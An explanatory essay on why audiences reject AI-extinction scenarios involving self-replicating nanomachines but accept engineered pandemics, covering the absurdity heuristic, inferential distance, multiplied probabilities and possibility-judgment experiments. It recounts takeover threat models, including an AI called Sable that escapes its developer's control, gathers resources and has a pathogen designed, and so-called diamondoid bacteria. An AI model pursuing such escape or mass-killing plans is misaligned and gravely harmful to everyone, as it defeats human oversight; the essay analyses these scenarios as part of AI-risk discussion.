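# The absurdity heuristic and inferential distance in judging how AI could kill people

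## Two ways an AI might kill everyone, and how people react to them

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Some researchers argue that a misaligned system far better than people at science, planning and persuasion would probably cause human extinction, because it would have uses for the planet's energy and matter and no reason to keep people alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of these researchers, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, and has written about the danger since the early 2000s.

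The argument covers an AI system's goals and abilities but leaves open the kill mechanism, the physical means by which the system could cause mass death or extinction. Listeners therefore ask how software could do this when it runs on machines that people own, power and can switch off. A Gizmodo writer calls it a "surprisingly common" objection that a very smart computer would lack the means or the motivation to end humanity, though he finds the objection ridiculous. Yudkowsky's general reply, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, is that a sufficiently capable system with any reasonable channel to the outside world would find its own way to overwhelming power. Listeners can neither picture nor check this, so advocates add an example.

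Two common examples of how an AI might kill everyone are inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves and causing a pandemic. People who make the case for AI risk often report that audiences dismiss the machines as science fiction but take the pandemic seriously. One possible explanation is the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim improbable because it does not resemble what one knows. Another is inferential distance, the number of unshared concepts or steps a listener needs before a claim makes sense. A third is that the machines are in fact much less likely than the pandemic.

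### The nanomachine answer

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building machines and products by positioning molecules precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed possible designs in *Nanosystems* (1992).

Since about 2006, Yudkowsky has illustrated how an AI might kill everyone with a scenario about molecular machines. In the early version, the AI starts with an internet connection and a superb understanding of proteins, the chain-like molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. It designs proteins that would act as machine parts, orders the corresponding DNA from commercial laboratories, and finds a person to put the products together without knowing what they are for. The result is a crude molecular device, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has general-purpose machines that replicate. Yudkowsky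 imagined that this might take about a week. In a later telling, he added that what the AI did next hardly mattered, since any technology beyond this would be overkill from a human point of view.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky added an ending to the sequence. The machines are now "diamondoid bacteria", tiny robots of diamond-like material that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and says it would probably do something better that no human has thought of. He says he chose nanotechnology because others had already analysed in some detail what physics allows there.

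He seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in 2021, and it did not appear in the scientific literature. He later started writing "covalently bonded" bacteria instead, because the older term drew people into disputes about whether anyone knows how to assemble diamond from single atoms. A physicist replied that the new name was worse, since covalent bonds also hold ordinary bacteria together.

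The longest version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and there the disease comes first. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which gets copies of itself out of the company's control and quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers. Because rival laboratories may build a competitor, Sable sets out to weaken human control, but it still depends on people to keep its hardware running. It makes a second AI, specialised in biomedicine, to design a contagious disease. Within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, robots fill the empty jobs, and the illness returns among the survivors.

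Molecular machines appear only in the following chapter. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself and rapidly becomes a superintelligence. It builds improved versions of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in every living cell, and then self-replicating factories as strong as diamond, which may double in number every hour. Humanity dies out at this stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence would probably kill people deliberately, but they say people might instead die as a side effect, for instance when waste heat from its power plants boils the oceans. The disease in the story kills a great many people and makes the rest replaceable, but it does not kill everyone.

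The two men explain on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, why they arranged the story this way. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Sable could have leapt straight to superintelligence, which they consider entirely plausible, but that so fast a story "would have made the scenario feel less plausible". *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the final chapter as their actual best guess about what physics permits. In a technical supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they concede that self-replicating microscopic factories may seem to strain credulity, and say that they deliberately wrote a takeover that does not require the AI to manufacture things with atomic precision. So the most prominent advocates of the nanomachine answer moved it to the end of the story partly because of what readers would find plausible,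 though they still considered it likely themselves.

They also keep the argument from depending on any one example. According to SuperSummary, they say in the closing pages of the story that the details are illustrations and only the ending is a prediction, and they compare humanity's position to that of a human playing the chess program Stockfish, who can't predict its moves but can easily predict who will lose. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with such a title should be full of evidence that everyone will die, but isn't.

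Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay about the nanomachine scenario, argued over the same point by analogy. Suppose someone warns that a lone saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever asked how, answers that he will blow up the boiler. One commenter held that if no lone saboteur could blow up the boiler, that is at least some evidence against the danger. Another version of the analogy replaced the saboteur with MacGyver, a television hero known for improvising his way out of trouble, and put the warning in a list of 43 points. Ruling out one method does little to reassure people who already believe they face someone that resourceful, but the sceptic doubts that the AI would be.

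### The pandemic answer

An engineered pandemic is an epidemic caused by a deliberately modified or designed pathogen. In this answer, the AI designs one or more such pathogens, or helps a person do so, and the outcome is worse than anything in recorded history. The listener has lived through COVID-19 and can follow the story without imagining a new kind of machine.

Some advocates recommend it for that reason. One suggested to Yudkowsky that frequent engineered pandemics would get the point across without going far beyond existing biology, and would be inferentially closer for many people. The charity 80,000 Hours made a similar choice about another part of the story when it made a video of the Sable scenario, which it presents in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the retelling* explains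 that the makers replaced several of Sable's invented abilities with ones closer to those of current language models. They didn't think the book was unrealistic, but they wanted viewers to see that the risk might not require a great breakthrough in how AI systems work.

Yudkowsky rejected using a pandemic as the example instead of nanotechnology, partly because the machines in his story both kill people and replace them. He replied that an AI needs its own means of manufacture before it makes sense for it to kill the humans who keep its computers running, and a pandemic wouldn't provide that. He also worried that talk of pandemics would remind people of films in which the heroes find a cure. Others in the exchange answered that a superintelligence could get by with ordinary robots, or could keep a small human workforce alive until it had built replacements. Yudkowsky doubted that existing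 robots under moderately intelligent control could rebuild an economy after a collapse.

### What people have said about the nanomachines

Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the movement in which much of this debate takes place, has cited "diamondoid bacteria" as grounds for dismissing AI risk and called the idea "patently ridiculous". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, included the same phrase in a list of images that had given the subject an air of "unreality" for him. Both report a similar feeling, but Torres treats it as a reason to reject the argument, while Carlsmith thinks it should be noticed and then set aside, because technologies that feel unreal sometimes arrive.

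Around 2013, a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, made an earlier and more detailed complaint in *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older name for an AI with good goals). The writer, who worked in materials science, said that casual talk of nanotechnology "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". He would have dismissed the whole subject as soft science fiction if he had read about the chain from smart computer to nanobots before he came to trust the site's other essays. He was nervous about showing the material to colleagues. One commenter agreed that the detail was needlessly science-fictional and likely to trigger "absurdity heuristics".

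The writer also gave physical reasons for his alarm, which may have come from expertise and not just unfamiliarity. He said that moving individual atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and that the equations governing them become very hard to solve as particles are added. He compared the task to making chosen Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. His preferred example was an AI that manipulates people, rigs elections and out-plans its opponents as chess computers do, not one that starts a pandemic. The post is therefore good evidence of discomfort with nanotechnology, but no evidence that disease persuades better.

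He also pointed out that an AI that kills people with nanotechnology cannot be more likely than an AI that kills people by any means, although the added detail can make it sound more likely. A commenter on *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* thought much of the scepticism about AI risk arises because many people give low odds to superintelligence, low odds to nanotechnology, and even lower odds to both together. In a hypothetical example, someone who gives each a one in ten chance and multiplies them gets one in a hundred. This is correct only if the two are independent. Advocates say they are not, because in their scenario the superintelligence invents the nanotechnology, so the relevant figure is the chance of nanotechnology given a superintelligence.

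In these exchanges, there is very little evidence for the claim that audiences find pandemics more credible. One advocate said the pandemic version had worked for him, meaning that people took him seriously and seemed to change their priorities. Another found that it came across as "less sci-fi", but he put his sample at fewer than ten. He had also tended to offer the pandemic to people who were already highly sceptical of nanotechnology and still wanted a concrete example, so his listeners were not a representative sample. Both men were judging their own persuasiveness. Scott Alexander, reviewing the 2025 book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, noticed a related pattern in the dispute between those who want cautious messages about AI and those who want blunt ones. Each side believes that the message it sincerely holds is also the better publicity. The reports about pandemics may well be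 accurate, and they are a reason to look for better evidence.

### When a reaction tracks plausibility

If the difference is real, it could still be either a sound judgment or a prejudice. A reaction tracks plausibility if it would change when the listener learned new facts about what is feasible, but not when the idea only became more familiar. Someone who would still disbelieve after learning of every relevant discovery fails this test, as does someone who is persuaded by a film that taught them nothing about what can be built.

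A reaction can be correct without meeting the definition, which concerns what the reaction depends on. For example, someone who laughs at everything that sounds like science fiction will be right about most of it. Most people presumably respond partly to evidence and partly to how strange an idea sounds.

Real events seldom change only one of the two factors. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes into which proteins fold. He remarks in *AGI Ruin* that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts those shapes. The critics may have updated on the evidence. But AlphaFold 2 also made the idea of an AI that understands proteins familiar from the news, which could also explain why they ask less often.

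Changing only the name is a cleaner test. If a listener scoffs at "diamondoid bacteria" but accepts the same machine under a duller label, he is reacting to how familiar it sounds. The comparison with algae is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their supplement on nanotechnology that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. They offer nature as an existence proof, a natural or built example showing that a kind of thing is physically possible. A listener who becomes less skeptical on hearing this may only be reassured by a familiar example. He may also have noticed an implication of something he already knew, which is a good reason to change his mind.

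### Possible, achievable soon, lethal to all

Someone who says "That could never happen" may mean that the mechanism is physically impossible, that an AI couldn't bring it about soon, or that it would kill many people but not everyone.

The weakest claim is that the mechanism is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, however long the engineering might take. Whether an AI could bring it about soon depends on experiments, equipment and time as well as intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares make this distinction in the supplement, writing that showing nanotechnology to be achievable in principle does not show that early smarter-than-human systems could build it. They guess that such systems could, because they think the work is mostly thinking and expect the testing to be fairly quick. The materials scientist on LessWrong had doubts about both claims. He did not dispute that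 clever new arrangements of atoms were possible, but he did dispute that people lacked only the intelligence to build a machine that could make any of them.

Yudkowsky deliberately sets his threshold at the death of everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, and that if anyone survives, the problem of alignment has been solved. A catastrophe as deadly as the worst plagues in history would therefore fall short of what he predicts. The commenter on *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* explains why the difference between killing most people and killing everyone also matters to the AI. If it cannot kill everyone at once, the survivors have time to retaliate, and while it depends on a few data centres and the electrical grid, they have targets to attack.

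Which of these claims people dispute depends on the example. Listeners accept at once that a pandemic is possible, since pandemics happen, and the open question is whether one could leave no survivors. With nanomachines, the dispute tends to be about whether anyone could build them, and few people get as far as asking how many they would kill. So a listener who calls the pandemic believable and the nanomachines absurd may be agreeing that a pandemic could kill many people while denying that nanomachines will soon kill everyone. He could hold both opinions without being influenced by familiarity.

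## The theory: absurdity as a signal and distance as an obstacle

Yudkowsky described both the absurdity heuristic and inferential distance in blog posts in 2007. The first post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, starts from representativeness, psychologists' term for judging how probable something is by how well it fits a type. Yudkowsky (2006) retells the best-known demonstration in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. Students read that Linda, an invented woman, was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. 89% of the 88 students then ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

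Yudkowsky suggested that absurdity appears to be the reverse of this, with a bad fit making an event seem improbable, whether the event is an egg unscrambling itself or a machine thinking. He also guessed that the brain might have separate machinery for detecting absurdity.

He also suspected that people react more strongly when an absurd claim supports a plan or might hide a trick. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but if he asks for your wallet and promises that a little blue man will bring you gold in return, he is probably a thief. People who tell the nanomachine story often also ask their listeners for something, such as support for a ban on advanced AI, so some of the hostility may be suspicion of the speaker. But people who tell the pandemic story make the same request, so suspicion alone can't explain why listeners receive that story better.

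### When the heuristic misleads

Most things that sound absurd are false, and LessWrong's *absurdity heuristic*, a later summary of the idea, calls the habit of judging them unlikely "very useful as a form of epistemic hygiene". Yudkowsky listed three circumstances in which this habit becomes a bias.

In the first case, the listener knows a law that ought to override the impression. Most objects fall when you let go of them, but a helium balloon rises. Someone who understands why objects fall can calculate that the balloon will rise, and how fast, and should believe the calculation however strange the result. Yudkowsky's other example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest. In 1913 prosecutors accused him of fraud for selling shares on the promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, a claim they described as absurd. This example fits less well, because Yudkowsky doesn't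 mention any calculation that the prosecutors ignored, and they may not have known enough.

In the second, more general case, the listener has some kind of abstract evidence but goes with the surface impression anyway. Yudkowsky's example is studies that find additional spending on medicine has no net effect. A person who rejects them only because "medicine cures", rather than because he found a flaw in the method, is showing absurdity bias.

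In the third case, the regularities behind the impression do not last through the period being forecast. Yudkowsky thinks that the future usually looks absurd from fifty years away. He still thinks there are limits on what can happen, and points out that no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter noted that nuclear reactions do break the law in its 1850 form, and that the law holds today because physicists count mass as a kind of energy. Another commenter objected that nobody has done enough research on which features of the world stay stable, and for how long, to support such a strong statement.

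Advocates of the nanomachine scenario can appeal to the first and third cases. They can treat Drexler's published designs as the equivalent of the balloon calculation, and they can cite the long record of surprising technologies as evidence that today's sense of the normal is a poor guide. However, a listener who cannot follow the designs has to take somebody's word that they are backed by a correct calculation.

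### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim in the post is that the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" over the last few centuries. Maximum entropy here means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, which for a yes-or-no question means answering 50%. In his view, people who called things absurd would have done better to admit that they didn't know.

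One commenter doubted this, because things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened are a "highly self-selected sample". A fair test would include every absurd-sounding prediction from 1900, and most of those never came true. The commenter also remembered a list of forecasts from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly right. That list is weak evidence for either side, since it included ordinary expectations as well as strange ones.

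How often would absurd-sounding claims have to come true for Yudkowsky to be right? A logarithmic score gives an answer. It awards a forecaster the logarithm of the probability that he gave to whatever happened, so that confident errors cost a great deal. Suppose that "absurd" means a probability of 1%, and that a fraction *f* of the claims with this label come true. The average score is then

*f* · ln(0.01) + (1 − *f*) · ln(0.99),

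while someone who always answers 50% scores ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The two are equal when *f* is about 0.15. So calling things absurd does worse than pleading ignorance only if more than about 15% of the claims turn out to be true.

Suppose someone calls ten claims absurd and gives each a 1% chance. If one comes true, his forecasts gave about nine times as much probability to what actually happened as ten answers of 50% would have given. If two come true, they gave about a tenth as much. Another commenter, also using the 1% figure, noted that when one claim in ten comes true, a person who said 1% does much worse than a person who said 10%. The 10% forecasts gave about four times as much probability to what happened. In that case, the person who said 1% is overconfident, but he still does better than someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time.

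The threshold falls as people become more confident, and some evidence suggests that extreme confidence is often misplaced. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter cites an experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. The last column below follows from the same scoring rule.

| Odds people gave that they were right | Answers that were wrong | Error rate at which "I don't know" scores equally well |
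|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 27% | 15% |
| 1,000:1 | 19% | 10% |
| 10,000:1 | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000,000:1 or more | 10% | 5% or less |

At each of these levels, people would have scored better by saying they didn't know. If listeners who call nanomachines absurd are this overconfident, Yudkowsky's claim holds for them too. But causes of death are a different subject from future technology, and the experiment did not measure how often strange technological claims come true.

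Ignorance implies a probability of 50% only when there are two possibilities. If someone lists a hundred detailed and mutually exclusive accounts of how an AI might kill people, spreading probability evenly gives each one 1%, the same figure as "absurd". Admitting ignorance about the future is therefore no reason to think any particular story about it has an even chance.

### Absurdity as weak evidence

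The commenter who raised the selected sample later distinguished between calling a claim "absurd" because it lacks surface plausibility and calling it "absurd" to mean that it is almost certainly false. A lack of surface plausibility is evidence against a claim, but it might be much too weak to support the conclusion that the claim is almost certainly false.

How strongly absurdity counts against an idea depends on how much more often infeasible ideas sound absurd than feasible ones do. Suppose people propose 1,000 kill mechanisms, of which 100 are feasible, and that half of the feasible ones and 80% of the infeasible ones sound absurd. Then 770 mechanisms sound absurd, 50 of them feasible. A listener who hears one of the 770 should lower his probability that it is feasible from 10% to about 6.5%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that absurdity can be real evidence and still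 justify only a small change in belief. The listener should drop to 1% only if infeasible mechanisms sound absurd eleven times as often as feasible ones.

If people call 80% of true stories and 80% of false stories absurd, a listener learns nothing about whether a story is true from hearing it called absurd. This is roughly Yudkowsky's third case, since he thinks that over a long enough period true stories sound as strange as false ones.

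In the same invented example, 50 of the 230 sensible-sounding mechanisms are feasible, or about 22%. A listener who knew nothing else would be right to give an ordinary-sounding mechanism, such as a pandemic, more than three times the probability of a strange-sounding one. Once he has looked at either mechanism in detail, he should mostly ignore how it sounded, because the details are better evidence.

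The rates also differ from person to person. Years of failed experiments have corrected a chemist's sense of what is absurd in chemistry. Someone who thinks nanomachines are absurd because he has seen them in films has had no such correction. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky worries about the opposite mistake, complaining that reporters recall the *Terminator* films almost as if the events had happened once and might happen again. In both cases the films are very weak evidence about feasibility, because film-makers choose their inventions for the story.

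In Yudkowsky's three cases, people already have better information and fail to use it. Scott Alexander noticed this in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, which he wrote after a reader objected to his mocking Neom, a planned Saudi development with a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He replied that every argument rests somewhere on a judgment of absurdity. He could calculate that the building would cost ten times its budget, but he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. Even if he checked that, he would still be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. People have to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of them.

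Alexander's rule for public argument is to stop at the first level that the other side accepts. Laughing at Neom was fine because the readers already thought it ridiculous. But sceptics of extrasensory perception needed to do more than laugh at a book full of purported studies, because people on both sides were looking for arguments. By this standard, laughing at nanomachines is not an adequate reply to someone who has read Drexler.

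For private thinking, Alexander offers only what he calls a mediocre answer. People can record predictions and see how often their "1%" events happen. They can reconsider when someone they trust asks them to, and occasionally check a fact they feel sure of. They can also ask why a claim came to their attention at all. A random number between one and a million deserves no thought as a guess, but Neom, a plan that a government has put $500 billion behind, needs some explanation. Alexander explains it by a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers. He admits that this is close to dismissing a view by psychoanalysing the people who hold it, a practice he hates. A sceptic could dismiss nanomachines in the same way, by saying that their advocates read a lot of science fiction, which might well be true even if the machines would work.

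### Inferential distance

Under Alexander's rule, the speaker goes back to what his audience already accepts. Yudkowsky gave the same advice in the second post, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, writing that a clear argument must start there and lay out each step. LessWrong's entry on inferential distance compares two listeners who hear the evidence for evolution. A physicist who had never heard of the theory would follow easily, because he already knows what counts as evidence and why scientists prefer simple explanations. Someone with no scientific background would need to learn both first, and a short conversation doesn't leave time for that.

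Yudkowsky thinks both parties expect the inferential distance to be short. The speaker goes back one step in his argument when he needs to go back two or more. The listener hears a claim with no visible support and concludes that the speaker is a liar or a fool. The speaker thinks he has explained himself, so he decides that the listener is slow.

His explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and everyone in the band shared the same background knowledge. A person who had found an oasis had to say where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is or why anyone should drink. In such a world, he argues, people almost never had to explain more than one new concept at a time, and anyone who made a claim without obvious support really was lying or mistaken.

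The evolutionary explanation is conjecture. Yudkowsky cites no anthropology in the post, and a commenter asked whether he was guessing or reporting a consensus. The same commenter doubted that all knowledge in ancestral bands was public, since shamans in isolated present-day cultures train for years and could hardly explain everything they know to a patient. Someone else proposed that evolution had made children gullible and adults sceptical, and another commenter made up an evolutionary story for the reverse to show how easy such stories are to invent. The observation that experts misjudge what others know is better supported. It doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation, and psychologists have studied a version of it under the name "the curse of knowledge".

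Even if the ancestral story is true, the listener's suspicion may be reasonable today. One commenter argued that people who accept claims many steps beyond what they know will accept nonsense along with the truth, because they can't tell them apart. Asking for every step protects against this. The speaker may also be at fault. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Clara Collier complains of "premises that aren't fully explained", and she has read much more about AI risk than the book's intended audience.

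### Counting the premises

How far does each kill mechanism lie from an ordinary listener? Suppose he already grants, for the sake of argument, that a very capable AI wants people dead. To accept the nanomachine story he must still accept something like the following:

1. Machines built from precisely placed molecules could do things that living cells cannot.
2. They could copy themselves from common materials, outside a laboratory.
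3. An AI could design them mostly by calculation, with few experiments.
4. Equipment that already exists would be enough to make the first ones.
5. Nobody would notice and stop the project in time.
6. The machines could reach and kill everyone.

To accept the pandemic scenario, he needs perhaps two new premises: that an AI could design a disease far worse than any natural one, and that such a disease could kill everyone. He already believes that microbes exist, copy themselves, spread unseen and kill people.

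If he gives each premise a probability of 0.7, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the nanomachine scenario, with its six premises, has a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. The pandemic scenario, with two premises, has a probability of 0.49. He therefore judges the pandemic about four times as likely, even though he finds each premise about nanomachines as believable as each premise about disease.

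This is probably part of the explanation for what advocates report, but the number of premises is somewhat arbitrary. The pandemic scenario also assumes that nobody would stop the project and that the AI can do without human workers afterwards. Yudkowsky rejected the pandemic as an example because of the second assumption. Adding both gives the pandemic four premises and a probability of 0.24. The list above is short because it leaves out whatever the listener takes for granted, some of which may be false.

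The premises also don't all have to get 0.7. If the listener thinks there is only a 10% chance that a disease could kill everyone, the probability of the pandemic story falls to 0.07, below that of the nanomachine story. He may not think very hard about that premise, because the rest of the story is familiar. Or experience may make him underrate it. Yudkowsky's chapter cites research on flood plain residents, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Someone who remembers COVID-19 might easily believe in another pandemic and still be unable to imagine one a thousand times deadlier.

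### Why multiplying can mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to found, uses this estimate as its main example. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

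Arbital grants that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had got through four stages would still have only an even chance at the next. Four surprising successes ought to change your opinion of the candidate, but it is hard to change it enough when you are only imagining them. Silver also counted a fight at the party convention as a required stage, but Trump never had to face one. People also avoid giving probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so a critic who keeps adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

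The nanomachine premises are open to the first of these criticisms. Suppose the listener is mainly unsure whether molecules behave predictably enough for an AI to engineer them, and gives that a 60% chance. Each of the six premises has a 95% chance of being true if they do, and a 32.5% chance if they don't. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true is now about 44%, nearly four times the figure from simple multiplication, because the premises tend to be true or false together.

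Multiplication is valid if each probability takes account of the earlier steps. The dispute is about whether people can do this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing the 2025 book, split AI catastrophe into five stages and arrived at a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control. He knew about the fallacy and said he had allowed for it, but Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed. In one stage, the blogger gave a 70% chance that the usual training, which rewards an AI for behaviour people like, would make it safe. In the next, he assumed that this training had failed and then, according to Harms, listed more of the same training among his reasons for hope.

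Harms also showed that the method can be used to frighten people. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next hundred, it has a 63% chance of going extinct over that period. A sceptic would ask where the 99% came from, and Harms asks the same about the other side's numbers.

Careful people who divide the question into stages can still reach very different estimates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave three premises of the argument probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95%, which implies a 77% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate was 5%. Soares thought even 77% was a little low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. Most of the gap between their estimates must come from their opinions about the premises.

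In 2006 Yudkowsky was more worried about the opposite error, finding a detailed story too plausible. His chapter describes an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983, and a second group judged the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities. People also tend to overestimate the chance that seven independent events will all happen when each is 90% likely. The correct figure is about 48%. The two warnings are compatible. Details may make the nanomachine scenario seem more plausible when it is told as a story, but people may still underestimate its probability when a critic lists the steps and asks for a probability for each.

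The remaining reply is that an AI needs only one method that works. Harms writes that if AIs can't build nanotechnology or mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules), they could use robots with guns. Ten unrelated methods with a 12% chance each would give a 72% chance that at least one succeeds. But the methods are related, because they all fail if the AI is less capable than its critics fear. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 12%. Advocates who say that the steps within one method are correlated should expect the methods to be correlated too. In any case, having many alternatives supports the claim that an AI could kill everyone, but a listener can accept that claim and still think nanomachines are far-fetched.

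### Fair doubt and missing background

A commenter on the inferential distance post argued that long informal arguments are almost worthless because the chance of an error grows with every step. That is fair, but he was wrong to add that more reliable steps would not allow a much longer chain. A chain is more likely than not to be sound for up to six steps if each is 90% reliable, and for up to 68 if each is 99% reliable. Mathematicians trust proofs with hundreds of steps because each step is close to certain.

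Whether the length of an argument is a reason to doubt it depends partly on what happens to its steps as the listener learns more. If six steps each reach a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them hold is still 0.94, so the length hardly matters. Evolution seems doubtful to someone without scientific training because they lack the concepts, but each step becomes firmer as they acquire them, and people who already have the concepts overwhelmingly agree. In this case the long chain reflects only missing background. If a step stays at 0.7 for people who know the subject well, or if they disagree about it, the length is a fair reason for doubt, and more explaining won't remove that doubt. It is also a fair reason for someone who can't check the steps and has only the advocate's word for them.

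Inferential distance explains doubts about some of the six nanomachine premises better than others. A listener who has never thought of algae as machines that copy themselves may become much surer of the second premise in a minute or so. But the materials scientist who complained on LessWrong doubted something like the third premise even though he was much closer to the subject than most listeners, so inferential distance doesn't explain that part of his reaction very well.

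In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky recalls that when he first thought about these technologies, he worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology, as the audiences in this debate reportedly do. After working through the problems in much greater detail, he came to worry more about the misuse of nanotechnology. He blames his first opinion on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by a single good or bad feeling, which makes a technology with wonderful benefits also feel safe. This would be a different cause from absurdity, and he doesn't say that nanotechnology ever struck him as absurd. He also doesn't say which facts changed his mind, so a reader can't tell whether learning the missing background would change anyone else's.

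## Laboratory experiments: how people decide what is possible

Yudkowsky proposed the absurdity heuristic in a blog post and did not test it. Psychologists have tested a related idea, the similarity heuristic, in which people judge whether an event can happen by how much it resembles events they know have happened. If people do this, they should find it easier to believe that an AI could kill them with a pandemic than with nanomachines, because they can remember a pandemic.

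Most people agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, although few know of a biological reason why 200 is impossible. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how children judge possibility, suggests that adults answer such questions by comparing them with cases they know. They have heard of people who lived a little past 100, so 120 seems close enough to be possible and 200 does not.

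### Similarity and belief in adults

Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, tested this idea with 80 events: 10 ordinary ones, 28 improbable ones, 14 that might become possible in the future and 28 that they considered impossible. One group of American adults rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen in real life. A second group rated whether they had heard of the event, or a similar one, really happening. Because nobody answered both questions, participants could not adjust one answer to fit the other.

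The average ratings for the 80 events had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of this was inevitable, because the events included some that everyone has heard of, such as people eating apples, and some unlike anything anyone has heard of, such as a person eating lightning for dinner. The researchers therefore set aside the events that people clearly recognised or clearly ruled out, which left 18. For these the correlation was 0.61, but with so few events this figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.84. The researchers also excluded 183 of the 303 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, but including everyone gave similar correlations of 0.92 and 0.57.

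The events on the list most like the nanomachines are those nobody has managed yet. Goulding and Friedman suggest that people think a brain transplant is possible because it seems similar to a heart transplant, and a journey across the Milky Way because it seems similar to a trip to the Moon. Both similarities are superficial, since a brain transplant would also require reconnecting the spinal cord, and even light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If people reason this way, an extremely hard feat can seem possible because it resembles a familiar one, while an easier feat with no obvious comparison may seem impossible.

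The same two psychologists extended this work in *Perceived similarity explains beliefs about possibility* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2023). The paper reports six experiments with 1,472 American adults, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. In the sixth experiment, they compared three explanations of why people believe an event could happen: that it resembles things that have already happened, that the world would look much the same if it did happen, or that it resembles something in fiction.

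| Kind of similarity | Link with belief (regression coefficient) | Fit of the model (AIC, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| To things that have already happened | 0.51 | 12,991 |
| Of the world to the present one, if the event occurred | 0.24 | 14,438 |
| To events in fiction | 0.12 | 14,746 |

All three kinds of similarity predicted belief, but similarity to past events predicted it best. Its AIC was more than 1,400 points better than that of the next-best predictor, and statisticians often treat a difference of ten points as large.

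That rival explanation comes from philosophy. David Lewis argued that we should evaluate a statement about what would have happened by comparing the real world with the most similar worlds in which the "if" part is true. Felipe De Brigard and colleagues turned this into a psychological hypothesis and tested it in seven studies with 6,405 people. *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (2021) reports that people thought an alternative to a real event more plausible when the world in which it happened seemed more like ours. The pandemic has an advantage over nanomachines because it resembles past events. Similarity between whole worlds does little to separate the two, since a world in which a disease has killed everyone is about as unlike ours as one in which nanomachines have.

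The coefficient for fiction is small but positive, so people were slightly more likely to believe in an event that resembled something in a story. This does not fit well with the view that nanomachines lose credibility because they sound like science fiction. However, novels and films contain many things that also happen in real life, such as wars and diseases, and this overlap alone could produce a positive link. A listener who says "that's science fiction" usually means that he knows the idea only from fiction. To find out whether that makes an idea less believable, researchers would have to compare events that are equally unlike anything real, some of them common in fiction and some not. Fitting a separate model for each kind of similarity does not make this comparison.

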